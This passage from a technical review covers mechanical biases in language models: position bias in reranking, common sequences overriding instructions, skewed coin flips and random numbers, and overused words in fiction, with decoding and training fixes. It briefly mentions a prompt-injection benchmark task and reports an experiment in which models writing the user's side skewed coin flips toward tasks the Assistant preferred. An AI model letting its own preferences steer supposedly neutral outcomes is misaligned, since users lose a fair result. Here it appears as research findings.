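| Qwen3-0.6B, trained on shuffled lists | 65.7 | 68.2 |
| Zephyr | 51.4 | 53.8 |
| RankZephyr (Zephyr, trained on shuffled lists) | 75.1 | 74.6 |

Training raised the small model's score by 17.1 points, compared with 6.0 for calibration. The pattern was similar on DL19, where training raised the score from 49.2 to 61.2, CapCal alone raised it to 54.5, and the two together raised it to 65.5. The paper's summary says that CapCal outperforms training on shuffled data, but these figures show the opposite. They do support using both on a small model.

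It is harder to tell how much of the gain from training came from removing the bias, because the training examples also taught the model how to rank, and NDCG does not separate the two effects. CapCal still added 2.5 points on DL22 and 4.4 on DL19 after training, which suggests that some position bias remained. RankZephyr lost half a point with CapCal on DL22, perhaps because it had little bias left to correct. It differs from the trained Qwen model in both size and training, so either could explain the different result.

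### Training on answers from every part of a text

Developers can create training questions whose answers may be anywhere in a long text. An, Ma and colleagues (2024) call this information-intensive training in *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context*. They argue that ordinary training on long texts does not teach a model that any position can contain crucial information. Their examples place short passages of about 128 tokens in texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. Some questions depend on a detail in one passage, and others require the model to combine information from several.

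They trained Mistral 7B on these examples. Its score on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about long stories, rose modestly from 23.5 to 26.9, while its accuracy on MMLU, which has short prompts, stayed almost the same (59.3% before and 59.2% after). Hsieh and colleagues used other models and other tests, so we cannot tell from the two sets of results whether training or attention calibration removes more of the bias.

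A later method, which Li and colleagues cite, uses the bias itself as a source of training data. *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to behave the same way when the relevant text is in a less favourable position as it does when that text is in a favourable one. The larger the difference in behaviour between positions, the more the model has to learn from.

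## Common word sequences that override the instruction

A model can also favour an answer because its words often occur together. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) asked models for a quote that starts "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy". The right next word was "heavy", but models often preferred the usual ending, "fonder". In *Mitigating the Influence of Distractor Tasks in LMs with Prior-Aware Decoding*, Douglas, Draguns and Gavenčiak (2024) report that GPT-4o, when told to write the numbers up to 30 except multiples of 13, left out 13 but included 26.

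The bias toward common sequences can override even correct reasoning that the model has just written. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 8B the coded word "jogjefm" and told it to move each letter one place back in the alphabet. The model correctly converted the letters one at a time to i, n, f, i, d, e and l, but then answered "infield" instead of "infidel". The first token of "infidel" is "inf", but the model produced the more likely token "in" and continued with "field".

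### Why common answers win

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, trace such errors to pre-training on next-word prediction. By Bayes' rule, the most probable answer to an input is the one with the highest value of

P(input | answer) × P(answer)

The second factor is the prior. In a deterministic task, such as decoding a cipher, only one answer fits the input, so the first factor should be zero for every other answer and the prior should make no difference. But a model learns the cipher imperfectly and gives some probability to answers that are almost right, so the prior can affect which answer it outputs.

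In one test, the correct decoding ended with "a bridge of their owl", and GPT-4 wrote "a bridge of their own". Suppose the model's knowledge of the cipher favours "owl" by 9 to 1, but "own" is 100 times as likely to end such a sentence. Multiplying these gives 9 × 1 = 9 for "owl" and 1 × 100 = 100 for "own", so the probability of "own" is 100/109, or about 92%. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's errors should look as if it did this calculation, not that it actually does.

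The experiment tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on ordinary sentences from a news site and on versions with some words replaced and their order scrambled. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy. The first cipher, rot-13, moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Pig Latin moves the opening consonants of a word to its end and adds "ay".

| Task | Answer is an ordinary sentence | Answer is a scrambled sentence |
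|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Put reversed words back in order | 97% | 53% |
| Translate Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |

The coded rot-13 texts were about equally improbable in both conditions, so the difference on that task came from the probability of the answers. If this explanation is right, the prior should also matter more when a model is worse at the task. With rot-10, a much rarer cipher, GPT-4 decoded a sentence about a university professor as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

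Writing out the steps helps, but it does not remove the effect. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) had GPT-4 decode seven-letter strings one letter at a time. Its accuracy ranged from 26% on nonsense such as "xcbrouw" to 70% on common words such as "mariner". GPT-4 was almost always right on an equivalent task with numbers instead of letters, so it could do the arithmetic.

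A preference for common text is useful when a user wants typing errors corrected, but it becomes a mechanical bias when the task calls for the exact text, however unlikely it is.

### Larger and newer models

McKenzie and colleagues ran a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, a pattern called inverse scaling. They gave prizes to 11 of 99 entries, and in four of those a strong prior conflicted with the prompt. One was Memo Trap, the set of altered sayings that includes the "heavy" example. Accuracy on it fell steadily with size in most model families, and GPT-4 did worse than a random choice between the two endings. In another, models had to repeat a sentence without correcting its errors, such as "prios" for "priors". Larger models corrected the errors more often, and the trend was stronger in two families trained on human judgements of their replies.

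A likely reason is that a small model has not learned the saying well enough for it to compete with the instruction. However, the Memo Trap scores may exaggerate the problem. McKenzie and colleagues point out that a model might start with "fonder" and go on to a longer ending that obeys the instruction.

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the contest's tasks on Google's PaLM models, which have up to 540 billion parameters. On six of the 11 tasks, including Memo Trap, accuracy fell at first and then rose again at the largest sizes. On four it kept falling, and on one it rose throughout. They suggest that small models can neither complete the familiar pattern nor follow the instruction, medium-sized models can only complete the pattern, and the largest can ignore it. But even where the trend reversed, the largest model often did no better than the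 smallest. Adding one worked example to the prompt stopped the decline on the four tasks where accuracy had kept falling.

Training a model to reason reduces the effect further. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did better than earlier models on many of the tasks, but its accuracy at decoding ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also wrote longer reasoning when the answer was improbable. McCoy and colleagues suggest running code for such tasks, since code applies a rule the same way whatever the answer is.

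OpenAI has since replaced o1-preview, and these results don't show how strong the effect is in 2026 models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the contest's results to illustrate inverse scaling. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) notes that many of the early cases reversed with scale and reports a new case in forecasting, which it attributes to overcommitment rather than distraction. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found 115 benchmark problems on which small open-weight models averaged 66.1% and large ones 41.5%. The paper selected these problems because larger models did worse on them, which partly explains the size of the gap. The problems also come from general benchmarks and don't test whether a model can depart from a familiar sequence.

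### Prior-aware decoding

Prior-aware decoding, the method that Douglas and colleagues propose, estimates the habitual continuation and subtracts it while the model writes. The software runs the model on the full prompt and on a weakened prompt without the instruction. For the saying, the weakened prompt is just "Absence makes the heart grow". It then combines the two sets of logits:

L = L_full + α × (L_full − L_weak)

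The coefficient α sets the strength of the correction. Because logits are logarithms of probabilities up to a constant, the formula gives each word a score of

P_full^(1 + α) / P_weak^α

Suppose the full prompt gives "fonder" a probability of 0.6 and "heavy" 0.4, while the weakened prompt gives them 0.9 and 0.1. With α at 1, the calculation has three steps:

1. Square the probabilities from the full prompt, which gives 0.36 for "fonder" and 0.16 for "heavy".
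2. Divide by the probabilities from the weakened prompt. The scores are 0.36 / 0.9 = 0.4 and 0.16 / 0.1 = 1.6.
3. Divide each score by their sum, 2. "Fonder" now has a probability of 0.2 and "heavy" 0.8.

The instruction raised the probability of "heavy" from 0.1 to 0.4 without making it the most likely word, and the formula extends that change. The formula resembles dividing out a label prior, but the software computes a new reference for every token, and the probabilities given the full prompt still count in the score.

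Douglas and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the model's prediction combines two others, one that follows the instruction and one that follows the habit:

P_full ∝ P_task^γ × P_habit^(1 − γ)

Here γ is the weight of the instruction. If the weakened prompt gives P_habit, solving for P_task gives the coefficient α = (1 − γ) / γ. This is 1 if the instruction and the habit have equal weight, and 2 if the habit has twice the instruction's weight. In practice γ is unknown, so the user has to choose α by trial.

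They tested the method on 11 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, and four tasks, which makes 44 combinations. Three of the tasks came from the inverse scaling contest and had still shown a decline in the largest PaLM model:

- **Prompt injection:** repeat a sentence that contains a command, without obeying the command.
- **Pattern breaking:** end a sequence such as "A, B, A, B, A" with an unexpected symbol.
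- **Redefinition:** use a new meaning for a familiar word or symbol.

For the fourth, they wrote prompts that ask for a changed version of a common sequence, such as the alphabet without D. A script produced the weakened prompts by deleting the task description. They chose coefficients of 1 and 2 as starting points and did not tune them for each task. When they later tried values up to 3, the benefit often levelled off and sometimes peaked and then declined.

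With a coefficient of 2, the probability of a correct answer rose in 41 of the 44 combinations. The table shows that probability, in percent, before and after the correction for four of the models and the average across all 11.

| Model | Prompt injection | Pattern breaking | Redefinition | Changed sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 88.9 → 99.7 | 5.1 → 2.3 | 60.9 → 62.6 | 0.7 → 27.6 |
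| Llama 2 13B | 32.7 → 41.7 | 4.1 → 46.5 | 56.8 → 83.6 | 41.2 → 58.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 52.2 → 82.4 | 14.1 → 53.8 | 65.4 → 87.6 | 44.3 → 57.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 80.5 → 85.5 | 28.5 → 24.4 | 51.4 → 79.1 | 52.6 → 64.9 |
| Average of all 11 | 69.0 → 79.7 | 8.0 → 22.7 | 57.1 → 73.0 | 20.7 → 37.8 |

Douglas and colleagues report a mean gain of 30 percentage points, but their results for individual models show an average gain of only about 15. They also report a median gain of 40%, which is relative, like a rise from 50% to 70%. Even after the correction, most models usually failed to break a pattern.

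When a prompt is hard to separate into an instruction and the material it applies to, the user can keep the whole prompt and weaken it by adding a sentence that tells the model to consider only the most recent instructions. This raised the average by less than one point, but it helped in all three combinations where deleting the task description had failed.

### Related methods that subtract something else

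Several other methods also compare two predictions and strengthen the difference. They differ mainly in which prediction they subtract.

| Method | Prediction that it subtracts | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding (2023) | A smaller model's, from the same prompt | Favour what the larger model has learned beyond the smaller one |
| Context-aware decoding (2024) | The same model's, without the supplied context | Make the model follow a document that contradicts its training |
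| Coherence boosting (2022) | The same model's, from only the text written so far | Keep a long text consistent with its beginning |
| Prior-aware decoding (2024) | The same model's, without the instruction | Weaken a habitual continuation |

Context-aware decoding uses a formula equivalent to that of prior-aware decoding. If a document names a company's new director, the model may still give the old director's name from its training data. Subtracting the prediction made without the document raises the probability of the new name. *CoS* (Pandey, He and colleagues) uses the same kind of difference to control how strongly context affects the reply. With the context "I am a toddler", for instance, a higher setting makes an explanation of Newton's second law more childlike.

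When Douglas and colleagues subtracted a smaller model's logits instead, with a coefficient of 1, results improved in only 10 of 16 combinations, and the median relative gain fell from 27% to 0.3%. The smaller model had received the same instruction, so the subtraction did not isolate the effect of the habit. On tasks with inverse scaling, the smaller model may also follow the instruction better than the larger one, in which case subtracting its logits moves the output away from the correct answer.

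### When subtraction removes the right answer

Common continuations are often correct, and subtracting them can then introduce errors. Suppose a model is writing the alphabet without D and has reached "A B C E F". The correct next letter is G, as in the ordinary alphabet. G has a probability of 0.9 and H 0.1 under the full prompt, compared with 0.99 and 0.01 under the weakened prompt. With α at 1, the score for G is 0.81 / 0.99 = 0.82 and the score for H is 0.01 / 0.01 = 1. H now scores higher, although G was much more probable under both prompts.

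The experiments cannot measure how often common word sequences override instructions, because the four tasks consist of cases where continuing the common sequence gives the wrong answer. In the alphabet example, the model only has to supply the letter after "A B C". A fair test would also count errors in the rest of the alphabet, and in ordinary requests that do not conflict with any common sequence.

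A smaller coefficient reduces the risk. With α at 0.5, G keeps a probability of 73%, and "heavy" still becomes more likely than "fonder" in the earlier example, at 62%. A large coefficient also magnifies random errors in the logits, since the formula multiplies the full prompt's logits by 1 + α.

Prior-aware decoding also needs a safeguard against very unlikely words. Suppose a stray word has a probability of 0.001 with the full prompt and 0.000001 with the weakened one. With α at 2, it scores 1,000, while "heavy" scores 6.4. Contrastive decoding avoids this by choosing only among the most probable words, and prior-aware decoding could do the same. Banning "fonder" would prevent the original mistake without any subtraction, but it would also block the word where it belongs.

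It also helps to check whether the model has a strong habit to correct. Douglas and colleagues measure the total variation distance between the predictions from the two prompts. A small distance means the instruction has little effect, which is the problem the method is meant to solve. On pattern breaking, the distance was 0.75 for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, one of the two models that did worse after the correction, and at most 0.12 for the other models measured. But on prompt injection, the distance was large for every model measured and the correction still helped, so a large distance is only a reason for caution.

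### Locating the prior and training it away

Zhang and colleagues looked for the layers of Llama 3 8B in which the prior appears. To measure the model's prior over the answers, they had it guess the answer to a cipher question before giving it the coded word. They then gave it the real questions and examined each of its 32 layers with the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to an earlier layer's activations to estimate what the model would predict if it stopped there.

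In most layers, the ranking of possible answers correlated significantly with the prior either on nearly all questions or on almost none. This pattern shows where the prior is visible, but it does not identify a single point where the prior takes over. The correlation also does not establish whether those layers cause the wrong answers.

They then tried to reduce the prior's influence on three tasks: counting repeated letters, decoding a cipher and forming acronyms. On counting, the original model did well on round numbers and scored zero on most others. One correction added "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt. The others used LoRA to fine-tune either the whole model or one layer on 2,000 to 8,000 examples. No answer in the test set had appeared in training, so the model could not succeed by memorising them.

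| Llama 3 8B | Counting | Cipher | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.5% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| Added instruction | 49.2% | 34.5% | 46.3% |
| Whole model fine-tuned | 37.5% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| One layer fine-tuned | 72.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The added instruction gave the model no new information about counting or acronyms, so its large effect on those tasks suggests that the model already had some of the needed ability. The instruction barely helped with the cipher. Fine-tuning one layer gave the best results on all three tasks, though the figures are somewhat optimistic because the table reports whichever layer did best. Training the whole model was less effective for counting, probably because it overfitted.

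Fine-tuning may have both weakened the prior and taught the model the tasks. To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues also trained it on multiplication and on writing a letter a given number of times, where the answers are so rare in ordinary text that no strong prior should favour any of them. Accuracy rose much less on these tasks, but they may be harder to learn from a few thousand examples, so the comparison is not conclusive. The counting errors are better evidence that the bias had shrunk. After training, the peaks at multiples of ten disappeared, and accuracy instead declined as the lists grew longer.

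Corrections along a single direction in the activations did not work reliably. Zhang and colleagues used a steering vector from earlier research to make the model rely more on the prompt than on its prior. Accuracy was 9.5% on counting and 3.9% on acronyms, both lower than with no correction. Removing a direction associated with word frequency gave 19.8% on counting but only 6.7% on acronyms. They conclude that the model encodes the prior in a way too complex for such linear methods. They did not test prior-aware decoding, which needs no such direction because it measures the prior's effect on the output for each prompt.

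## Coin flips and random numbers

In the cases so far, a model's prior competed with evidence for the right answer. A request for a fair coin flip contains no evidence for either side, so the answer depends only on the prior. No single answer is wrong, but "heads" and "tails" should each come up half the time, and a model that favours one has a mechanical bias.

A model can flip a coin without any randomness of its own because the software that samples its tokens uses a random number generator. At the usual temperature of 1, the flips are fair if "heads" and "tails" have equal logits, but if the logit of "heads" is 1.7 higher, heads comes up about 85% of the time.

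### Favourite answers

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found roughly this pattern in GPT-4o's coin flips. They made 200 separate requests for each kind of random choice, at temperature 1.

| Request | Favourite answer | Its share | Fair share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | heads | 85% | 50% |
| Whole number from 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% | 10% |
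| Whole number from 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% | 1% |
| Letter of the alphabet | G | 47% | 4% |

When GPT-4o was told not to pick its favourite number, 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls. Five other families of instruction-tuned models each had a favourite between 1 and 100 (73, 47, 53, 42 and 1). *FLIPS* (2026) uses irregularities in models' "random" sequences to identify the models.

The bias can also depend on the wording and language of the request. In *Failure to Mix* (2025), every model except Qwen 3 favoured "1" over "0", while Qwen 3 mostly favoured whichever option came first in the prompt. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) asked models for whole numbers from −10 to 10. Kimi K2.5 spread its answers almost evenly when the request was in English but collapsed completely when it was in Chinese. Most models overused ±3 and ±7.

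### How many flips a test needs

A large bias shows up quickly. Fifteen flips are enough to detect an 85% coin four times out of five, but a smaller bias takes many more. If p is the coin's true probability of heads, the number of flips needed is about

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

The 1.96 limits false alarms on a fair coin to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the bias (its power). The result is 194 flips for a 60% coin and about 780 for a 55% coin.

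In 200 flips, a fair coin gives between 86 and 114 heads about 96% of the time. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time averages 120 heads and falls outside that range about 79% of the time.

The formula assumes the flips are independent, so each one needs a fresh conversation. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked models for sequences of ten whole numbers from 0 to 10. A truly random sequence usually contains about three repeats, and only about one in 650 contains none. But for all the models with assistant training, the most common result was a sequence with no repeats. Avoiding repeats spreads the numbers out, so the overall counts looked much more even than they did when the models gave one number at a time. A tester who checked only the overall counts could have mistaken this for a reduction in bias.

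### Base models compared with trained ones

West and Potts compared the base model of Llama 3.1 with four further-trained versions at each of two sizes, 8B and 70B. They asked each model for a single number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers from each. The further-trained versions' answers were roughly ten or more times as far from an even spread as the base model's. Meta's instruction-tuned version answered "7" most of the time. "7" was also the base model's most common answer, though by a much smaller margin, so the bias probably starts in pre-training and later training strengthens it. Every 70B model was further from an even spread than its 8B counterpart.

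The same models played 500 games of rock-paper-scissors, ten rounds each, against a program that had access to their probabilities and always played the move that beats their most likely one. A player that chose at random would break even. The 70B base model won 34% of rounds and lost 49%, while Meta's instruction-tuned version won 17% and lost 67%. The trained models also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss.

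Jang and colleagues found a similar pattern with fair coins. The favoured side came up 55% of the time for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 91% for the instruction-tuned version, compared with 61% and 84% for Mistral 7B (figures converted from their distance measure). The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B always gave the same side. The one exception was a coin meant to land on one side 70% of the time, where instruction tuning brought Llama closer to the target.

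It is less clear which stage of training causes the narrowing. OLMo 2's developers released a checkpoint after every stage, and Jang and colleagues measured each one's average distance from five target distributions (0 is a perfect match). The distance rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning on example replies, 0.411 after preference training, and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The first two increases were about equal. Additional training does not by itself cause the narrowing, because a version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions of extra tokens, mostly without instructions, was no worse than the original base model.

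*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), a paper on repeated names in stories, cites research by Liu, who attributes the loss of variety to preference training alone and finds that supervised fine-tuning preserves it. The two findings may not conflict, because Liu counted distinct meanings among answers to factual questions. A model could keep several ways of answering such a question and still lose the ability to simulate a fair coin flip.

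### A coin flip with something at stake

A model can also lean towards heads for a reason that isn't mechanical. In the coin-flip experiment Marks and colleagues ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, described in the first section, heads in the printed example led to a question about the chance of rolling a total of 7 with two dice, while tails led to a request for a script to poison a city's water supply.

Marks and colleagues ruled out a preference for the word "heads" as the explanation for GPT-4o's result of 88% heads and 1% tails. They tested each pair of tasks both ways, swapping which task was assigned to heads, and the bias followed the task rather than the word.

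Swapping can also separate the two effects when both are present. Suppose the logit of "heads" is 4.5 higher than that of "tails" when heads leads to the favoured task, and 2.5 lower when tails does. The average of 4.5 and −2.5 is 1, which is the preference for the word. The remaining 3.5 in each direction is the preference for the task. Subtracting a prior for "heads" would remove the preference for the word but leave the preference for the task.

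The model was writing the user's half of the conversation, where the Assistant's preferences should not matter. Marks and colleagues give three possible explanations. The model itself may have taken on the Assistant's preferences, it may have learned to predict situations that turn out as the Assistant would like, or the Assistant's traits may carry over into any text the model writes. They don't think the result distinguishes between these explanations.

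### Temperature and rewording

Raising the temperature is the most obvious correction. A temperature of 2 halves the gap between two logits, which is the same as taking the square root of each probability and rescaling so that they sum to 1. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25. A higher temperature brings the two probabilities closer but never reverses their order or makes them exactly equal. Reducing the 0.9 to 0.55 requires a temperature of about 11.

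Some gaps are far larger. On some of the distributions that Jang and colleagues tested, the logits of GPT-4o's top two answers differed by more than 14, which means odds of over a million to one. Getting a 70/30 split would require a temperature of nearly 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

High temperatures also raise the probability of every irrelevant token. Suppose "heads" has a probability of 0.9, "tails" has 0.099, and the remaining 0.001 is divided equally among 100,000 other tokens. At a temperature of 2, those other tokens would have a combined probability of 89%. Real models don't divide the remainder so evenly, so the effect is usually smaller, but it is why people rarely set the temperature far above 1.

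Rewording the request did little for GPT-4o. Jang and colleagues tried eight ways of asking it for one draw at a time, including naming the bias, giving examples and having it work through a sampling algorithm, and the average distance from the target stayed between 0.43 and 0.52. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, had more success with Llama 3.1 70B. They asked it for a 1 or a 0 with probabilities from 0% to 100%. When the prompt stated only the probability of a 1, the model's frequencies were off by 25 percentage points on average. Stating both probabilities cut this to 12 points. The best wording differed from model to model, and longer reasoning had no consistent effect.

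### Getting a fair result from biased flips

The mathematician John von Neumann found a way to get fair results from a biased coin without knowing its bias. His method is to flip the coin twice and count heads then tails as heads, and tails then heads as tails. If both flips match, they are discarded and the process starts again.

With a 90% coin, heads then tails has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and tails then heads has 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the result is exactly fair. Only 18% of pairs are usable, which means an average of 5.6 pairs, or about 11 flips, for each result. For a coin with probability p of heads, the average number of flips is

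1 / (p(1 − p))

which is also the answer to one of the exercises in *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), a test of language models on a textbook about randomised algorithms. GPT-4o's 85% coin would need about eight flips. The cause of the bias makes no difference, so the method would even work on the Claude example, at about 90 usable flips per result. It never finishes with a model that always gives the same side.

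The two flips must be independent, so they can't come from the same conversation. Suppose a model starts with heads 85% of the time and always gives the opposite result second, because two identical results seem less random. Every pair is then usable, and 85% of them count as heads, so the bias is unchanged.

Xiao and colleagues' method, verbalized rejection sampling, is also meant for uneven targets, such as a 1 with 30% probability and a 0 with 70%.

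1. An ordinary program flips a fair coin and proposes a 1 or a 0.
2. The model reads a description of the target, the fair coin and the proposal, and decides whether to accept. It should accept every 0, and accept a 1 with a probability of 0.3 / 0.7, or 43%.
3. After a rejection, the program makes a new proposal.

Out of 100 proposals, the model should accept about 50 zeros and 21 ones, so ones make up about 30% of the 71 accepted. This method cut Llama 3.1 70B's average error over four wordings from 20 percentage points to 6. The error of three other models also fell, in most cases by more than half.

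This method's success is surprising, because accepting a proposal 43% of the time is itself a biased coin flip. One reason it works is that the fair coin reduces the effect of the model's errors. If the model accepts a 1 with a probability of 53% instead of 43%, the final share of ones is 35% instead of 30%, so a 10-point error becomes a 5-point error. The wording of the prompt also helps. When Xiao and colleagues removed the outside randomness by always proposing a 1, the error was still only 12 points.

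For a fair coin, however, the method doesn't help, because the right decision is to accept every proposal and the answer is then the program's own coin flip. In one printed example with an uneven target, the model correctly calculated an acceptance probability of one third, stated that it had no random numbers, and rejected the proposal because a third is less than a half. If it always did this, a target of 75% ones would produce 100% ones.

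*String Seed of Thought* (2025) has the model generate its own randomness by writing a long random-looking string and deriving the answer from it. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 32 characters and added up their numerical codes. An even total meant heads and an odd total meant tails. Thirteen of the codes were odd, so the total was odd and the answer was tails.

This can work even if the model picks some characters more often than others, because the small amounts of randomness in each character add up. If each character independently had only a 10% chance of an odd code, the sum of 32 codes would still be odd 49.96% of the time. The string must vary between calls, and the model must add correctly. The sampling algorithm that failed in tests by Jang and colleagues relied on a random number that GPT-4o picked itself, and any bias in that choice directly affects the result.

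If the model can run code or call a random number generator, none of this is necessary, as Xiao and colleagues say. They present their method for systems in which the model has only text to work with. When a generator is available, the system should pass on its result directly, since asking the model to choose again would bring back the bias.

### Asking for the distribution

Models can often describe a distribution that they cannot sample from. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to state the probabilities, or to list many sample answers in one reply, the average distance from the target fell to 0.03. For a fair coin, the user gets 50% for heads and 50% for tails, and a program can then use those probabilities to make the draw.

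This matters most in survey research, where some researchers give a model the profiles of many imaginary people and treat each reply as one person's opinion. On questions from American opinion surveys, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all 50 repeats for 57% of person-question pairs. The combined answers were 0.46 away from the real results. Asking the model once for the whole population's distribution of answers cut the distance to 0.22. For studies that need a separate reply from each imaginary person, shuffling the options and rewording the question between calls reduced the distance by 21%.

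In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to open-ended requests. For example, the prompt asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of just one joke. A request for one joke tends to produce the most typical joke, but the most typical list of jokes is varied. They report 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity in creative writing.

The advantage may come from asking for a list rather than from asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as a plain request for all possible answers, or worse. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request covered 92.8% of the answers when placed in the user's prompt. The original verbalized-sampling prompt, which puts its instruction in the system prompt, covered 77.6%. Much of that difference came from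 the placement, since the plain request covered only 76.3% when it was in the system prompt.

### Whether raters cause the narrowing

*Verbalized Sampling* also offers an explanation of why training narrows a model's choices. People tend to prefer text that feels familiar, so raters give typical replies better marks even when they are no more useful. The paper calls this typicality bias and writes the reward as

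reward = usefulness + α × log P_base(reply) + noise

where P_base is the probability of the reply under a base model and α is the strength of the preference for typical text. To estimate α, it used 6,874 pairs of replies from HelpSteer, a set of human ratings. Both replies in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same rating for correctness. The estimates were 0.57 and 0.65 with two different base models, and both were clearly above zero.

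Preference training balances the reward against a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model. If two replies are equally useful, the best trade-off is

P_trained ∝ P_base^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose a base model gives heads a probability of 0.55, α is 0.57 and β is 0.1. Then γ is 6.7, and raising 0.55 and 0.45 to that power and rescaling gives heads a probability of 79%. The slight lean towards heads becomes a strong one even though nobody preferred heads on its merits. This fits what West and Potts found, since "7" was already the base model's most likely answer.

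Typicality bias cannot be the whole explanation. OLMo 2 became worse at random choices after supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preference judgements, and the Mistral model that Jang and colleagues tested was, according to public descriptions, trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Verbalized Sampling* treats typicality as one cause among several and notes that supervised fine-tuning can also narrow a model's outputs. Ordinary fine-tuning shows the model one reply per prompt and trains it to make that reply as likely as possible, whereas a fair coin flip requires heads and tails to be equally likely.

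### Training on even targets

Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, changed the training target instead. For each prompt they listed many valid answers, gave each one its desired probability and minimised

loss = −Σ P_target(answer) × log P_model(answer)

For a fair coin, a model that gives heads a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 1.20. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, only when the model gives both sides a probability of 0.5. Ordinary training on a single right answer would instead push the probability of one side towards 1.

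The researchers trained chat or instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B using LoRA, with at most 50 training steps and changes to less than 0.1% of the weights. The target was an even spread from 1 to 10 for numbers, and a sample of 200 American baby names for first names. Entropy measures how evenly the numbers are spread, and its maximum for ten numbers is 2.30.

| Model | Entropy of numbers, before → after | Different names in 1,000 tries, before → after |
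|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 1.16 → 2.28 | 170 → 442 |
| Llama 2 | 1.07 → 2.29 | 129 → 490 |
| Mistral | 1.88 → 2.30 | 225 → 479 |

The models still produced fewer different names than a real sample of 1,000 babies, which had 714, but most of the names they produced were not among the 200 in the training set. Without the training, the models would have needed a temperature above 10 to reach the same entropy. This is the paper's most direct comparison of a data-level fix with an inference-time correction.

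The effect carried over to tasks outside the training set. After training on the ranges 1 to 10 and 1 to 100, Llama 2 also gave nearly even results for 1 to 45 and for prompts worded differently. In a harder test, Zhang and colleagues trained each model on five of six kinds of random choice (names, African countries, fruits, dates, numbers and occupations) and tested it on the sixth. Entropy rose considerably every time, though for countries and fruits it stayed well below the level reached by training on them directly.

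They then asked the Llama 2 model trained on all six tasks for 1,000 fictional biographies, a task it had not been trained on. Training had reduced the number of people named Evelyn from 284 to 11, the number born in 1985 from 764 to 211, and the number of women from 966 to 762. The remaining gender imbalance disappeared only when they trained a model directly on 210 balanced sets of details, which gave 487 women and 478 men. Scores on MT-Bench, a general test of chat ability, hardly changed after training on the six tasks.

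The method needs a list of valid answers, so it does not apply directly to stories or other open-ended text. Someone also has to decide what the right distribution is. A "random name" could mean any name with equal probability or a name as common as it is in the population, and a model that chooses names too evenly would get the second wrong. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also uses fine-tuning, and treats both too much variety and too little as faults to correct.

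## Overused words and phrases

A model's overuse of a name or phrase becomes visible only when you read many of its stories and see the same ones recur. Critics call this repetitive writing "slop". Researchers detect it by comparing model text with human writing.

### The frequency ratio

Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, divide a pattern's frequency in model text by its frequency in human text:

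ρ(p) = f_model(p) / f_human(p)

The pattern p is a word or a run of two or three words. Runs leave out very common words, so "voice barely above a whisper" counts as "voice barely whisper". A ratio of 1 means the model uses p as often as people do. Each model responded to 2,000 story prompts from Reddit. The table shows some of the highest ratios for Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google.

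| Pattern | Times as frequent as in human text |
|---|---|
| "Elara" | 85,513 |
| "unsettlingly" | 3,833 |
| "shimmered" | 2,882 |
| "stammered" | 2,043 |
| "heart hammered ribs" | 1,192 |
| "voice trembling slightly" | 731 |
| "said voice devoid" | 693 |
| "felt profound sense" | 550 |

A name as rare in human writing as "Elara" needs only a few appearances in model output to have a high ratio, so a high ratio doesn't mean that a pattern is common. The form "It's not X, it's Y" was only about 6.3 times as common in some models' output as in human writing, but people use it often, so readers may notice the excess more.

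Different models overuse many of the same words and phrases. Paech and colleagues compared 67 models and found that "flickered" was among the 120 most overused words for 98.5% of them. They recommend making a separate list for each model because the lists were most alike within a model family.

### How the human corpus changes the ratio

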